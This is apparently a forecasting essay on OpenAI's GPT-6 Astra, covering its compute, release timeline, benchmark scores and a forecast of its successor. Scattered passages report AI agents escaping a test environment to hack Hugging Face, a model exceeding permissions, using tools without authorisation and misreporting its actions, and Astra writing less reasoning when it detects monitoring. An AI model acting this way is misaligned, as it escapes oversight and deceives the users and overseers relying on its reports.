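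GPT-5.5 came out ten to eleven months after the first racks arrived. A forecaster who counted from when Building 2 was full and added the usual minimum of five months for pretraining and the pre-release period would have expected no release before late May 2026, a month after GPT-5.5 went on sale.

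## GPT-6 Astra measured against the forecasts

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, 392 days after GPT-5 and 56 days after GPT-5.6. OpenAI called the training run its largest ever and said it used more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. GPT-6 is a better test of compute forecasts than GPT-5, which was a poor one because OpenAI gave that name to a fairly small model.

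Only a limited set of organisations could use Astra on the first day. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI promised access for paying ChatGPT users and developers "over the coming days", and looser limits on cybersecurity work some weeks later. Astra costs developers $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $30 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is a new tier above Sol, so both the version number and the tier name changed.

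### When OpenAI trained it

OpenAI hasn't said when pretraining began or ended. When Stratechery asked whether Astra was "a new pre-train", Greg Brockman said the company wasn't discussing its internal details. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a filing for European regulators, states that the model "is not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model", which suggests a new base model. It also states that OpenAI's web crawler gathered data until about May 2026 and that the latest training data of any kind dates from 6 August.

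If the May data went into pretraining, the run was still going that month. The chip count also suggests this, because Abilene had only about 100,000 chips running until late May, and an OpenAI executive has said that pretraining used more than that. But pretraining can't have gone on much longer, because Sam Altman was already demonstrating Astra to officials in Washington in the last days of July, according to The Information, and a model needs weeks of reinforcement learning before it is fit to show. Pretraining therefore probably ended between late May and early July. That makes the pre-release period two to three and a half months, towards the short end of the usual range.

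The start of Astra's pretraining is harder to date. One independent tracker dates the pretraining from about January to about July 2026, but gives no evidence for either month. A January start would overlap with GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was pretraining until March, probably at the same site. OpenAI may have split the chips between the two models, or it may have started Astra in the spring.

The leaked code names don't help, because they conflict. AutoKaam's *2M-Token GPT-6 Torches Anthropic's Lead* reported that OpenAI had finished pretraining GPT-6, code-named Spud, on 24 March and would launch it in May or June. OpenAI released Spud in April as GPT-5.5. At the end of August, 凤凰网's *ChatGPT新模型Bel被曝预训练完成，参数高达10万亿* (2026) repeated a different rumour, that Astra's base model was called Doug and that OpenAI had already pretrained a successor, Bel, with 10 trillion parameters. The March report may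 well have been right about the training run, but its readers would still have expected the wrong model, because OpenAI had not yet used the name GPT-6 for anything.

### How much compute it took

OpenAI has not published Astra's total training compute. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the training in general terms and gives no figure for chips, time or FLOP. The European filing puts the text data at "more than 10 trillion tokens", which is the highest range on the form and has no upper limit. Even an exact token count would not be enough to calculate the compute without the number of parameters.

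The chip count is well supported. Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* attributes it to Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, and Brockman told Stratechery that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* quotes a similar number from Nvidia's chief executive, but one sentence describes the hardware as server racks. At 72 chips per rack, that many racks would hold more than seven million GPUs, many times what the site could power.

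Four months of pretraining on 100,000 of the Abilene chips gives about 1e27 FLOP, or roughly 50 times GPT-4. The true figure could easily be half or double that. If the run lasted only two months, the total would be about 5e26. If it started in January and used the whole site, adding the new buildings in late May, the total by early July would be about 2e27. Using a lower-precision number format or adding the compute for reinforcement learning would raise any of these figures.

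The best guess for GPT-6's training compute is 1e27 FLOP, about 20 times as much as GPT-5 used. The five whole-number steps from GPT-1 to GPT-6 multiplied compute by about 15, 250, 70, 2.4 and 20. The step to GPT-6 was large again, but only a fifth of what the hundredfold rule requires.

### What delayed the release

Astra's development was interrupted twice in the summer of 2026. The first interruption followed an accident that did not involve Astra. During a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed the accident in July. It stopped some of the training of Astra and other new models for two weeks while it secured its research computers.

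The second interruption was about Astra itself. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had "critical" cyber capabilities. Under OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, a model has critical cyber capabilities if, without much human help, it can either find unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems and write working attacks for them, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the same day that the company would slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards.

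The suspicion was correct. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have described those flaws, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had known about. In tests run by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the "critical" rating and said the safeguards were now good enough for release.

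Those safeguards took a lot of engineering. OpenAI had to move its work on Astra into better isolated computing environments, and on 18 August a significant number of jobs were still waiting to be moved, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It also began monitoring everything Astra did with tools, which it estimated would take about 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored. Forecasters now have to subtract the compute used for monitoring. If a job needs 100 chips and its monitors need another 20, only 83% of the chips are doing the job.

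| Date in 2026 | Event | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| January or spring | Pretraining begins | An unsupported tracker entry, or inference |
| Late May to early July | Pretraining ends | Inference from data and chips |
| July to mid-August | Two-week pause in some reinforcement learning | OpenAI, without exact dates |
| 6 August | Latest training data | OpenAI |
| 7 August | Possible "critical" rating announced | OpenAI |
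| 28 August | A large reinforcement learning run restarts | OpenAI |
| 1 September | "Critical" rating confirmed | OpenAI |
| 3 September | Release to selected organisations | OpenAI |

The two-week pause was over by 18 August, when OpenAI was already describing it as finished, so accounts that date it from 14 to 28 August can't be right. A separate, larger run for future versions of Astra restarted on 28 August, six days before the launch, and almost certainly contributed nothing to the model that customers got.

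The pause and the later safety work seem most likely to have delayed the release by two to four weeks. OpenAI says only that it delayed parts of the development and release over "several weeks". The delay was about two weeks if the pause held up work that the release depended on and the later safety work overlapped with normal testing. Adding the pause to the full 27 days between 7 August and the release gives a maximum of nearly six weeks. That is hard to believe, because it means OpenAI would otherwise have been ready to launch Astra around 23 July, two weeks after GPT-5.6. Ordinary testing would also have filled some of August, since METR's testing of GPT-5 the year before took three weeks.

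### Where the government review fits in

The Information reported on 1 August that OpenAI intended Astra to be the first model to go through the Trump administration's planned framework for voluntary pre-release reviews of up to 30 days. The administration was trying to finish the framework that weekend.

OpenAI released Astra to selected organisations on 3 September and to the public later, the order the framework provides for. But OpenAI also had its own reasons to start with a small group, so this doesn't prove the framework set the schedule. On 7 August the company promised to work with government agencies on testing the model, but neither side has published when the agencies got access.

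A full 30-day review ending on 3 September would have started on 4 August. It would have fallen almost entirely within the weeks when OpenAI was strengthening its safeguards, so it might have added nothing to the delay. When a review and a company's own safety work run at the same time, the release date depends on whichever takes longer, and adding the two durations together would overstate the delay. The review would matter more for a model that was otherwise ready, as GPT-5.6 seems to have been when the government asked for a staggered release.

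### A name chosen in the last month

On 1 August, 33 days before the release, OpenAI had not decided whether to call the model GPT-6 or give it another number in the GPT-5 series, such as GPT-5.7, according to The Information. "Astra" was also a tentative name, for a class of models that would join Sol, Terra and Luna.

OpenAI's statements of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September refer to the model only as Astra. The European filing, last updated on 2 September, is the earliest of these documents to call it GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI may have settled on the name privately some weeks before, but outsiders had no official confirmation until a day or two before the release.

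By August, pretraining was over and the number of chips was fixed. OpenAI could have given the same model either name, so information about the data centre couldn't have settled which one it would choose. But the evidence of how good Astra was changed that summer. The model had helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, and its cyber skills had frightened the company into slowing down. OpenAI hasn't explained its choice, but if it saves whole numbers for models that will impress people, as its treatment of Orion suggests, these results probably mattered more than the size of the run.

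### Scoring the forecasts

In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that OpenAI's next flagship, which it called "GPT-6" in quotation marks, would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It expected the low-compute gains from reasoning training to run out just as Abilene and other large sites were opening. Epoch said the prediction could fail if developers ran short of good pretraining data or of tasks for reinforcement learning.

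Epoch's prediction was almost certainly right. In 66 days, 100,000 Abilene chips can match even the highest estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute, 5.7e26 FLOP, so Epoch would be wrong only if Astra's pretraining was improbably short or inefficient. The prediction was also fairly safe, since it set no date and would have been correct for anything from a slightly larger model to one a hundred times the size. Epoch's reasons are harder to check because OpenAI hasn't said how it divided the compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

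Vladimir Nesov more specifically expected OpenAI to have a larger flagship in mid to late 2026, when it would have enough of Nvidia's large-memory racks to serve one to its many users. Astra arrived in that window. Its price, double Sol's for input and two-thirds higher for output, suggests a bigger model, although OpenAI could also be charging more because it has few rivals at this level or because of the monitoring. GPT-5.5, which was probably also larger than its predecessors, came out in April, slightly ahead of Nesov's schedule. Whichever of the two counts as the larger flagship, the supply of racks was a good guide to the timing of larger models, and Nesov's forecast didn't depend on their names.

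Altman said in August 2025 that GPT-6 would arrive faster than GPT-5 had, according to CNBC. GPT-5 came 877 days after GPT-4, so any release before 1 January 2028 would have made him right. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra sixteen months before that date. The forecast was correct and more cautious than most of Elon Musk's, but it allowed too wide a range of dates to be very useful.

The hundredfold rule did worst. Two steps up from GPT-4 multiply its compute by 10,000, to 2.1e29 FLOP. At the usual growth of fivefold a year, that takes:

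ln 10,000 / ln 5 ≈ 5.7 years

Counting from March 2023 gives a forecast date of December 2028, 27 months after the actual release. The compute forecast was about 200 times too high. A run of that size would take 67 years on 100,000 Abilene chips and nearly 17 years on all eight buildings.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, used a version of the rule that counts *effective compute*, which is raw compute multiplied by the improvement in training methods. If new methods get the same result from a third of the FLOP, each FLOP counts as three old ones. A new model number therefore requires less hardware under this version. Todd forecast GPT-6 for 2028, at a cost of about $6 billion.

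That was at least sixteen months too late, and the predicted cost was several times too high. A GB200 chip costs about 1.6 times as much to run as an H100, or $3.20 an hour if an H100 costs $2. Running 100,000 of them for four months costs about $920 million. Reinforcement learning would add to that, but it would have to cost more than five times as much as pretraining to bring the total to $6 billion.

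Effective compute itself still works much better than raw compute as a basis for numbering. If every hundredfold increase over GPT-4 adds one to the version number, then:

implied number = 4 + ½ · log₁₀(multiple of GPT-4)

Astra's raw compute is about 48 times GPT-4's, which implies a version number of 4.8. Effective compute also counts improvements in training methods. If methods improved threefold a year over the three and a half years between the two releases, they add a further factor of about 45, for a total of roughly 2,200 and an implied number of 5.7. This happens to be the alternative label that The Information mentioned. If methods improved fourfold a year, the number would be 5.9.

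The same calculation gives about 4.8 for GPT-5, so OpenAI was generous with that name and only slightly generous with GPT-6. But these calculations are made in hindsight, which leaves room to choose a convenient factor for training methods, the least certain part of the formula. Changing that factor from three to four moves the result by 0.2, the difference between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6.

The most accurate forecast of the release date came from a rule that ignored compute. It used the median interval between OpenAI's releases, calculated on the day GPT-5.6 came out, and gave 31 August, three days before Astra's release. This accuracy was partly luck. Other reasonable ways of counting the releases missed by 17 and 21 days, and without the safety delay Astra would probably have come out some weeks earlier, which would have made the rule's error larger.

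| Forecast | Date | Compute | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, September 2025 | None given | Almost certainly right | Right, but used as a placeholder |
| Nesov | Right | Larger model, probably right | No name needed |
| Altman, August 2025 | Right, but very broad | None given | Right |
| Hundredfold rule | 27 months too late | About 200 times too high | Wrong for a run of this size |
| Todd, effective compute | At least 16 months too late | Cost about six times too high | Wrong for a run of this cost |
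| Median release interval | 3 days too early | None given | No help |

Prediction market contracts paid only if both the date and the name were right. A contract on the release of a model called GPT-6 by 30 June 2026 paid nothing, so traders who believed the March reports about Spud and bought contracts for May or June lost their money. A contract with a 31 August deadline expired three days too early. One with a 30 September deadline would have paid, but on 3 or 4 September the outcome still depended on whether access for selected organisations counted as a release.

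The Information's report shows how much the name mattered to the value of a forecast contract. Suppose a trader on 1 August was 90% sure that OpenAI would release Astra by the end of September, and thought GPT-6 and GPT-5.7 equally likely as names. A contract on "GPT-6 by 30 September" was then worth 0.9 × 0.5, or 45 cents. Knowing that the release would meet the deadline would have raised its value to only 50 cents, while knowing that the name would be GPT-6 would have raised it to 90. A contract on "OpenAI's next flagship model" would not have depended on the name.

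### Whether the model deserved the number

Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for which OpenAI published both models' scores, but by widely varying margins. The first two rows below come from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests. OpenAI ran many of the other tests itself.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 | 63.1 |
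| Artificial Analysis Coding Agent Index | 67.0 | 65.1 | – | 68.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% | – | 65.0% | 63.6% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 96.0% | 94.6% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% | 73.2% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench 4.0) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 52.6% |
| Office automation (AutomationBench) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% | 26.9% |

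On the Intelligence Index, the broadest independent measure, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.3 points higher than GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 had gained about four points over GPT-5.5 on an earlier version of the index, though its version number rose by only 0.1. Astra also scored below three Claude models with lower version numbers, the two in the table and Fable 5, which scored 62.1. Gemini 3.8 Flash, from Google's line of smaller and cheaper models, scored 58.7, within three points of Astra. The two were almost level on DeepSWE, a programming test, where Flash scored 73.8% and Astra 74.1%.

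These scores are compatible with a major update, because an index that averages many tests can hide a large improvement in a few of them, and some tests leave little room to improve. The previous model had already scored 94.6% on GPQA Diamond, for example, so Astra could gain at most 5.4 points. Astra's largest gains were in long tasks that involve using software. It more than doubled Sol's score on AutomationBench, and on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it did better than Sol while taking about 40 minutes per task instead of 75. In mathematics, it helped prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie within 186 of each other, improving on the previous best bound of 240. People who wanted an agent for office work or research mathematics had good reason to consider Astra a new generation, even though it ranked behind Fable 5.1 overall.

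The most striking result in OpenAI's announcement, Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score, calls for more caution. The test gives a model unfamiliar games without the rules and compares the number of moves it needs with the number people need. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote attached only to Astra's score, OpenAI ran the test through its own software for developers, which changed two settings "to better match real-world performance". OpenAI added that the changes were not aimed specifically at ARC-AGI-3.

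Such settings matter more in a game than in an ordinary exam. The software around a model, often called a harness, controls what the model can see at each move and what it can remember from earlier ones. A model that works out on move 20 what a blue square does, but can't see that reasoning on move 21, has to work it out again, and the wasted moves lower its score even if it wins. OpenAI didn't name the two settings in its announcement, but its developer software can carry a model's earlier reasoning from one step to the next, so memory is a plausible candidate.

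The 92-point gap between Astra and Sol therefore reflects both a better model and a different setup. Using the same test setup for every company makes models easier to compare, while adapting it to a particular model may better reflect what its customers get. Both results can be honest, but they shouldn't appear in the same ranking. On ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles don't require a long series of moves, the difference was much smaller, 95.0% against 92.5%, though Sol's score left little room for improvement. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs both tests, called Astra the best model it had ever tested and found that it needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The improvement was real, but the published scores don't show how much of it came from the model alone.

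OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna to Astra's system card on 22 September. If they came out that day, the Sol line's next release came 75 days after GPT-5.6, close to the previous gap of 77 days. For customers already paying for Sol, GPT-6 Sol was a more natural successor than Astra, though its new number depended on a decision OpenAI had made about a different model.

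## A worked forecast of the model after GPT-6

On 6 September 2026, three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated the company in a post that mentioned "400K GPUs coming online next". That figure is the best public clue to the size of OpenAI's next large pretraining run. Training on that many chips for four months would use about four times GPT-6's compute. The name of the resulting model is harder to predict than its release date, but OpenAI would most likely release it around September 2027, a date that could easily be four months off in either direction.

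### Which chips Huang meant

The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang didn't say when or where the chips would start running, or who would pay for them. He most likely meant the chips at the finished Abilene site, because he was replying to Chase Lochmiller, the chief executive of Crusoe, which built the site, and its eight buildings hold about 400,000 chips in total. If so, the 400,000 includes the chips that trained GPT-6.

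If Huang meant 400,000 additional chips, at least 100,000 of them would have to go somewhere else. OpenAI announced five more sites in September 2025, which together with Abilene would provide about 7 gigawatts over three years, according to *OpenAI shows us the money*. But Epoch AI found that none of the other US Stargate sites were operating in April 2026, so Abilene is well ahead of them.

The chips are probably Blackwells, the generation that includes the GB200, although OpenAI had hoped to have newer ones by now. OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia for at least 10 gigawatts of systems, with the first phase due in the second half of 2026 on Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin. Nesov estimates that a 72-chip Rubin rack needs 225 kilowatts, so 400,000 Rubin chips would need 1.25 gigawatts. Abilene has only 824 megawatts for computing.

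Some Rubin systems were working by July 2026, when Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published performance results that SemiAnalysis cites. But it takes a long time to get from a working system to a released model. Microsoft had its first GB200 racks running in October 2024, according to *GTC 2026 recap* (Lockwood, 2026). GPT-5.2, the first OpenAI model trained even partly on such racks, came out 14 months later, and GPT-5.3-Codex, the first trained entirely on them, came out after 16 months. The same lags, counted from July 2026, put OpenAI's first Rubin-trained model between September and November 2027. It could come a little earlier, because the Rubin systems may have been running for some time before Nvidia and CoreWeave published their results.

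### How much compute the run could use

With the usual assumptions of four months, 40% utilisation and 16-bit numbers:

400,000 × 2.5e15 × 0.40 × 1.04e7 ≈ 4.2e27 FLOP

This is about 200 times the compute used to train GPT-4. Every input except the chip's speed is an assumption, and changing several at once moves the result a lot:

| Case | Chips used | Length | Format and utilisation | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-6 |
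|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the site, short run | 200,000 | 3 months | 16-bit, 30% | 1.2e27 | 1.2 |
| Poor utilisation | 400,000 | 4 months | 16-bit, 20% | 2.1e27 | 2 |
| Central | 400,000 | 4 months | 16-bit, 40% | 4.2e27 | 4 |
| Long run, lower precision | 400,000 | 5½ months | 8-bit, 29% | 8.3e27 | 8 |

The last column uses the central estimate of 1e27 FLOP for GPT-6, which could itself be wrong by a factor of two.

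Lockwood describes the Microsoft pretraining run behind the 20% figure. The run used 8,192 of Nvidia's B200 chips, reached about 20% utilisation and lost a tenth of its 510 hours to interruptions such as failures and restarts. OpenAI has had longer to learn how to use Blackwell chips, but its cluster would be almost fifty times as large.

Nesov forecasts 6e27 FLOP of pretraining for the largest models of 2027. This looks more optimistic than the central case, though it assumes the same hardware, a gigawatt of Blackwell chips, with Abilene as the example. Nesov assumes three months of training with 8-bit numbers at 40% utilisation. At 29%, which is more realistic for that format, the total falls to 4.5e27.

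Earlier forecasts missed in both directions. In spring 2025, Nesov thought a late-2026 model could be trained with up to 1e28 FLOP, ten times what GPT-6 probably used. Josh You of Epoch AI was too cautious and didn't expect a new training run of 1e27 FLOP before 2027.

OpenAI can probably afford the run. At $3.20 per chip-hour, the central case costs about $3.7 billion. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. If spending on research and development compute grows at that rate from about $9 billion in 2025, it would be $27 billion in 2026 and $81 billion in 2027. The run would take about 14% of the 2026 budget or 5% of the 2027 budget, close to the 10% that final training runs took in 2024.

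The supply of data is a bigger worry. Training takes about six FLOP per active parameter for each token, and Nesov thinks a model with one in eight parameters active should be trained on about 120 tokens per active parameter. With a budget of 4.2e27 FLOP, the model would have 2.4 trillion active parameters (19 trillion in total) and need 290 trillion tokens, but Nesov assumes only about 200 trillion unique tokens are available. OpenAI could repeat some of the data and make the model somewhat larger, at about 23 trillion parameters, or it could decide that a shorter run is better value.

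Serving such a model should be possible. At 4 bits each, its 23 trillion parameters take up about 12 terabytes. With another 12 terabytes or so for users' conversations, the model fits in two GB200 racks. Reading the memory would take 36 milliseconds per pass, which allows at most about 83 tokens a second if each pass produces three tokens.

### A smaller base model may come first

OpenAI may release another base model before it finishes a run on 400,000 chips. One candidate is Bel, the rumoured successor to GPT-6's base model. OpenAI had finished pretraining Bel by 26 August, according to a leak reported in IT之家's *AI竞赛升温* (2026). If its pre-release period lasts two to seven months, Bel would reach the public between late October 2026 and late March 2027.

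GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, inside that window, so customers may already be using Bel, but the leaks are too contradictory to tell. *OpenAI新模型12万亿参数大怪物曝光* (梦瑶, 2026) reported in October that people had found the label "GPT-6.2 Betelgeuse" in a screenshot from a third-party model tracker and guessed that it referred to Bel. The leaks also disagree about another code name, Doug. Alan D. Thompson, who keeps a widely used list of AI models, gives Doug as the internal name of GPT-6 itself (Thompson, *GPT 6*, 2026). But 机器之心's *OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* quotes a prolific leaker who said on 9 August that Doug was a different, larger model and would arrive by November at the latest. If that was right, GPT-6.2 could be Doug.

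The source of the Bel leak also said Anthropic had nothing to match Astra. Six days later Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which scored higher than Astra on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index.

Even if the leak about Bel is true, the model can't have used 400,000 chips, because Abilene had only about 200,000 running from late May until the end of August. If Bel had used all of them from 23 May to 26 August, at 40% utilisation, its training would have taken 1.6e27 FLOP. Nesov's sizing rule gives similar figures of 1.1e27 FLOP for a model with 10 trillion parameters and 1.6e27 for the 12 trillion in 梦瑶's headline. Bel would therefore be a modest step up from GPT-6. The dates below are for a model pretrained on most of a 400,000-chip cluster.

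### From a full cluster to a release

| Link | Early | Middle | Late | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All chips running at Abilene | 1 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 1 February 2027 | Epoch AI's estimate, its likely correction, and a guess for the late date |
| Full site to start of pretraining | 1 month before | 1 month | 4 months | GPT-5.5 for the early value; otherwise a guess |
| Pretraining | 3 months | 4 months | 5½ months | GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 |
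| Pre-release period | 1½ months | 3 months | 7 months | Grok 4.5, GPT-6 and GPT-4 |
| **Public release** | **Mid-February 2027** | **1 August 2027** | **Mid-June 2028** | Sum of the links |

The early value for the start of pretraining is negative because OpenAI probably started GPT-5.5 before its cluster was complete. OpenAI could have done the same in October with the 300,000 chips then running, though the run would get less compute. The late value allows for faults in a much larger cluster and for OpenAI first using the new chips to serve customers or run experiments.

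The earliest and latest dates are 16 months apart. The pre-release period accounts for 5½ of those months, the wait for pretraining to start for 5, construction for 3, and pretraining for 2½. Satellite images can track only construction, so better images would do little to narrow the forecast.

It is unlikely that every link will go well or that every link will go badly. If the delays are independent, a more realistic range comes from squaring each link's difference from its middle value, adding the squares and taking the root:

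early side: √(1² + 2² + 1² + 1.5²) ≈ 2.9 months

late side: √(2² + 3² + 1.5² + 4²) ≈ 5.6 months

This gives a range from early May 2027 to mid-January 2028. Delays can be longer than the time saved by finishing early, so the median date is later than 1 August, probably in late September. The true range is somewhat wider because the links aren't fully independent. For instance, a chip shortage would delay both pretraining and post-training.

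Growth trends give similar dates. If compute grows fivefold a year, as usual, a model with four times GPT-6's compute would arrive in mid-July 2027. OpenAI's spending grows threefold a year, and Epoch estimates that computing per dollar improves by a factor of 1.35 a year. Together, these rates give a date at the end of August. Spending also covers serving customers, so it is only a rough guide to training runs.

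A reasonable forecast is about a 20% chance of a public release by the end of June 2027, 50% by the end of September and 75% by the end of the year. There is about a 10% chance that the model is never released to the public.

### What could keep the model from the public

For at least a month before it released Astra, OpenAI had a stronger model than the ones it was selling. Thompson quotes its 1 August statement that an internal version of Astra had produced its new mathematical results. Axios reported that OpenAI then slowed the release to add safety testing. On 26 August, eight days before the launch, TIME wrote that the company's leaders would not estimate how the new safeguards would affect the date. OpenAI could keep a later model for internal use only.

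If OpenAI kept the model for internal use only, it would never release the model, even if a forecast of the training run were accurate to the week. OpenAI would have some reason to do this, because a strong model can help with research without being sold. But it would give up the income from a run that cost billions, while Anthropic and Google kept selling their models. A delayed release therefore seems much more likely than a permanent hold.

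The most recent delay seems to have held up the Astra line for weeks rather than months. 梦瑶 recounts a Wall Street Journal report from late September that GPT-6.1 Astra, due in October, had failed internal safety tests. It had exceeded its permissions, used outside tools without authorisation and sometimes misreported its actions to users. By 17 November, GPT-6.2 Astra was out and Epoch AI had published tests of it.

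A much larger model could take longer to test because one of OpenAI's main safety checks, reading the model's written reasoning, is becoming less useful. 吕 reports that Astra solves many tasks with less written reasoning than earlier models, and may write even less when it detects monitoring. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has called this kind of monitoring fragile, and the company is working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity instead. If the next large release has to wait for those methods, nobody can predict its date, which is a good reason to keep seven months as the late value for the pre-release period.

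Pachocki also published an essay on the day of Huang's post, arguing that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The Next Web reports that he expects voluntary slowdowns to become common, and that he signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. His view counts for more than an outside critic's because he runs the research that would produce this model.

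The government's voluntary review would probably add little delay, because its 30 days can overlap with OpenAI's own testing. Compulsory limits are harder to account for in a forecast. The June export control directive kept Claude Fable 5 from the general public for 19 days, and a similar order before a launch could delay a finished model for as long as officials wanted.

### What could bring it forward

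AI models could shorten some of the links. In the TIME article that Thompson quotes, an interviewee said Astra can take an experimental idea, write it into OpenAI's code, run the experiment and return the results, and can also work from a research paper to do what used to take a human researcher a week. If such help halved the month before pretraining and cut the pre-release period from three months to two, the middle date would move from 1 August to mid-June.

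It would shorten pretraining itself less, because that depends mostly on the chips. Better software could raise utilisation, and going from 20% to 40% would halve the time needed for the same compute, but the central case already assumes 40%. AI researchers also need chips for their experiments, perhaps the same chips used for pretraining. Models also still have limits. When Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and four other models on its own work in November, none met the standard it sets for employees.

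OpenAI could also start sooner by taking chips from other work. In March it shut down its video app, Sora, to free computing capacity for GPT-5.5 and other priorities, The Decoder reported. Its own inference chip, Jalapeño, could also free capacity. According to SemiAnalysis, Jalapeño produces more output per megawatt than Rubin did in the July results, so if OpenAI gets enough Jalapeño chips to serve its users, it can use more of its Nvidia chips for training.

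The simplest way to finish earlier is to shorten the training run. Training for two months on 400,000 chips would still give 2.1e27 FLOP, twice GPT-6's compute, and would bring the middle date forward to the start of June.

### What the model might be called

| Possible label | In its favour | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-7, in any tier | Repeating the 392 days from GPT-5 to GPT-6 gives 30 September 2027 | Its effective compute fits a lower number |
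| GPT-6.3 or higher, Astra | OpenAI called GPT-5.5 a 0.1 step despite its new base | OpenAI may want a bigger name for its largest run |
| GPT-6.x in a new tier, such as Betelgeuse | OpenAI created the Astra tier for its previous largest run | The only sign of Betelgeuse is a leaked screenshot |
| No public name | OpenAI may keep the model internal or use it to train smaller ones | It would give up most of the income |

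Thompson's timeline lists "GPT-7 due" for 2027 without giving a reason. The effective compute formula gave 5.7 to 5.9 for GPT-6. For a 4.2e27 FLOP model released in September 2027, it gives 6.2 if training methods improve threefold a year and 6.5 if they improve fourfold. Calling this model GPT-7 would require OpenAI to round up much more than it did for GPT-6.

The name also depends on the pace of smaller releases. GPT-6.2 Astra followed GPT-6 Astra by at most 75 days. If OpenAI continues at that rate, it will release about four more Astra models by the end of September 2027 and reach GPT-6.6. It could then continue the sequence by calling the large new model GPT-6.7, or start a new series with it. OpenAI was still undecided between GPT-5.7 and GPT-6 a month before it launched Astra, so it probably hasn't chosen a name yet.

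A 40% chance of the name GPT-7 seems reasonable. A contract on "GPT-7 by 30 September 2027" would then be worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 cents, plus a few cents for the chance that OpenAI gives that name to a different model, such as one built on Bel.

### What would change the estimate

In the middle case, OpenAI starts pretraining around 1 January 2027 and finishes around 1 May. If a credible report showed that the run had already started in October or November, the forecast release would move earlier by about as many months as the start did. If there is still no sign of a run by April, the middle forecast for the release moves to November or later, and it becomes more likely that OpenAI is waiting for Rubin chips. Nesov's figures imply that a Rubin chip does 1.6 times as much work as a GB200 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as much in 8-bit.

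News that pretraining has finished would help most, since it would leave only the pre-release period to estimate. Such news needs checking against the number of chips, because a January report that OpenAI has finished pretraining its largest model ever could easily be about Bel or another run on part of the site.

Later signs are more precise but give less notice. METR got access to GPT-5 four weeks before its release, and Altman showed Astra to officials in Washington about five weeks before customers got it. A new flagship at twice Astra's price would suggest a much larger model. OpenAI gave a GPU count for Astra at launch, so it may say at the next launch whether the new model used all 400,000 GPUs.
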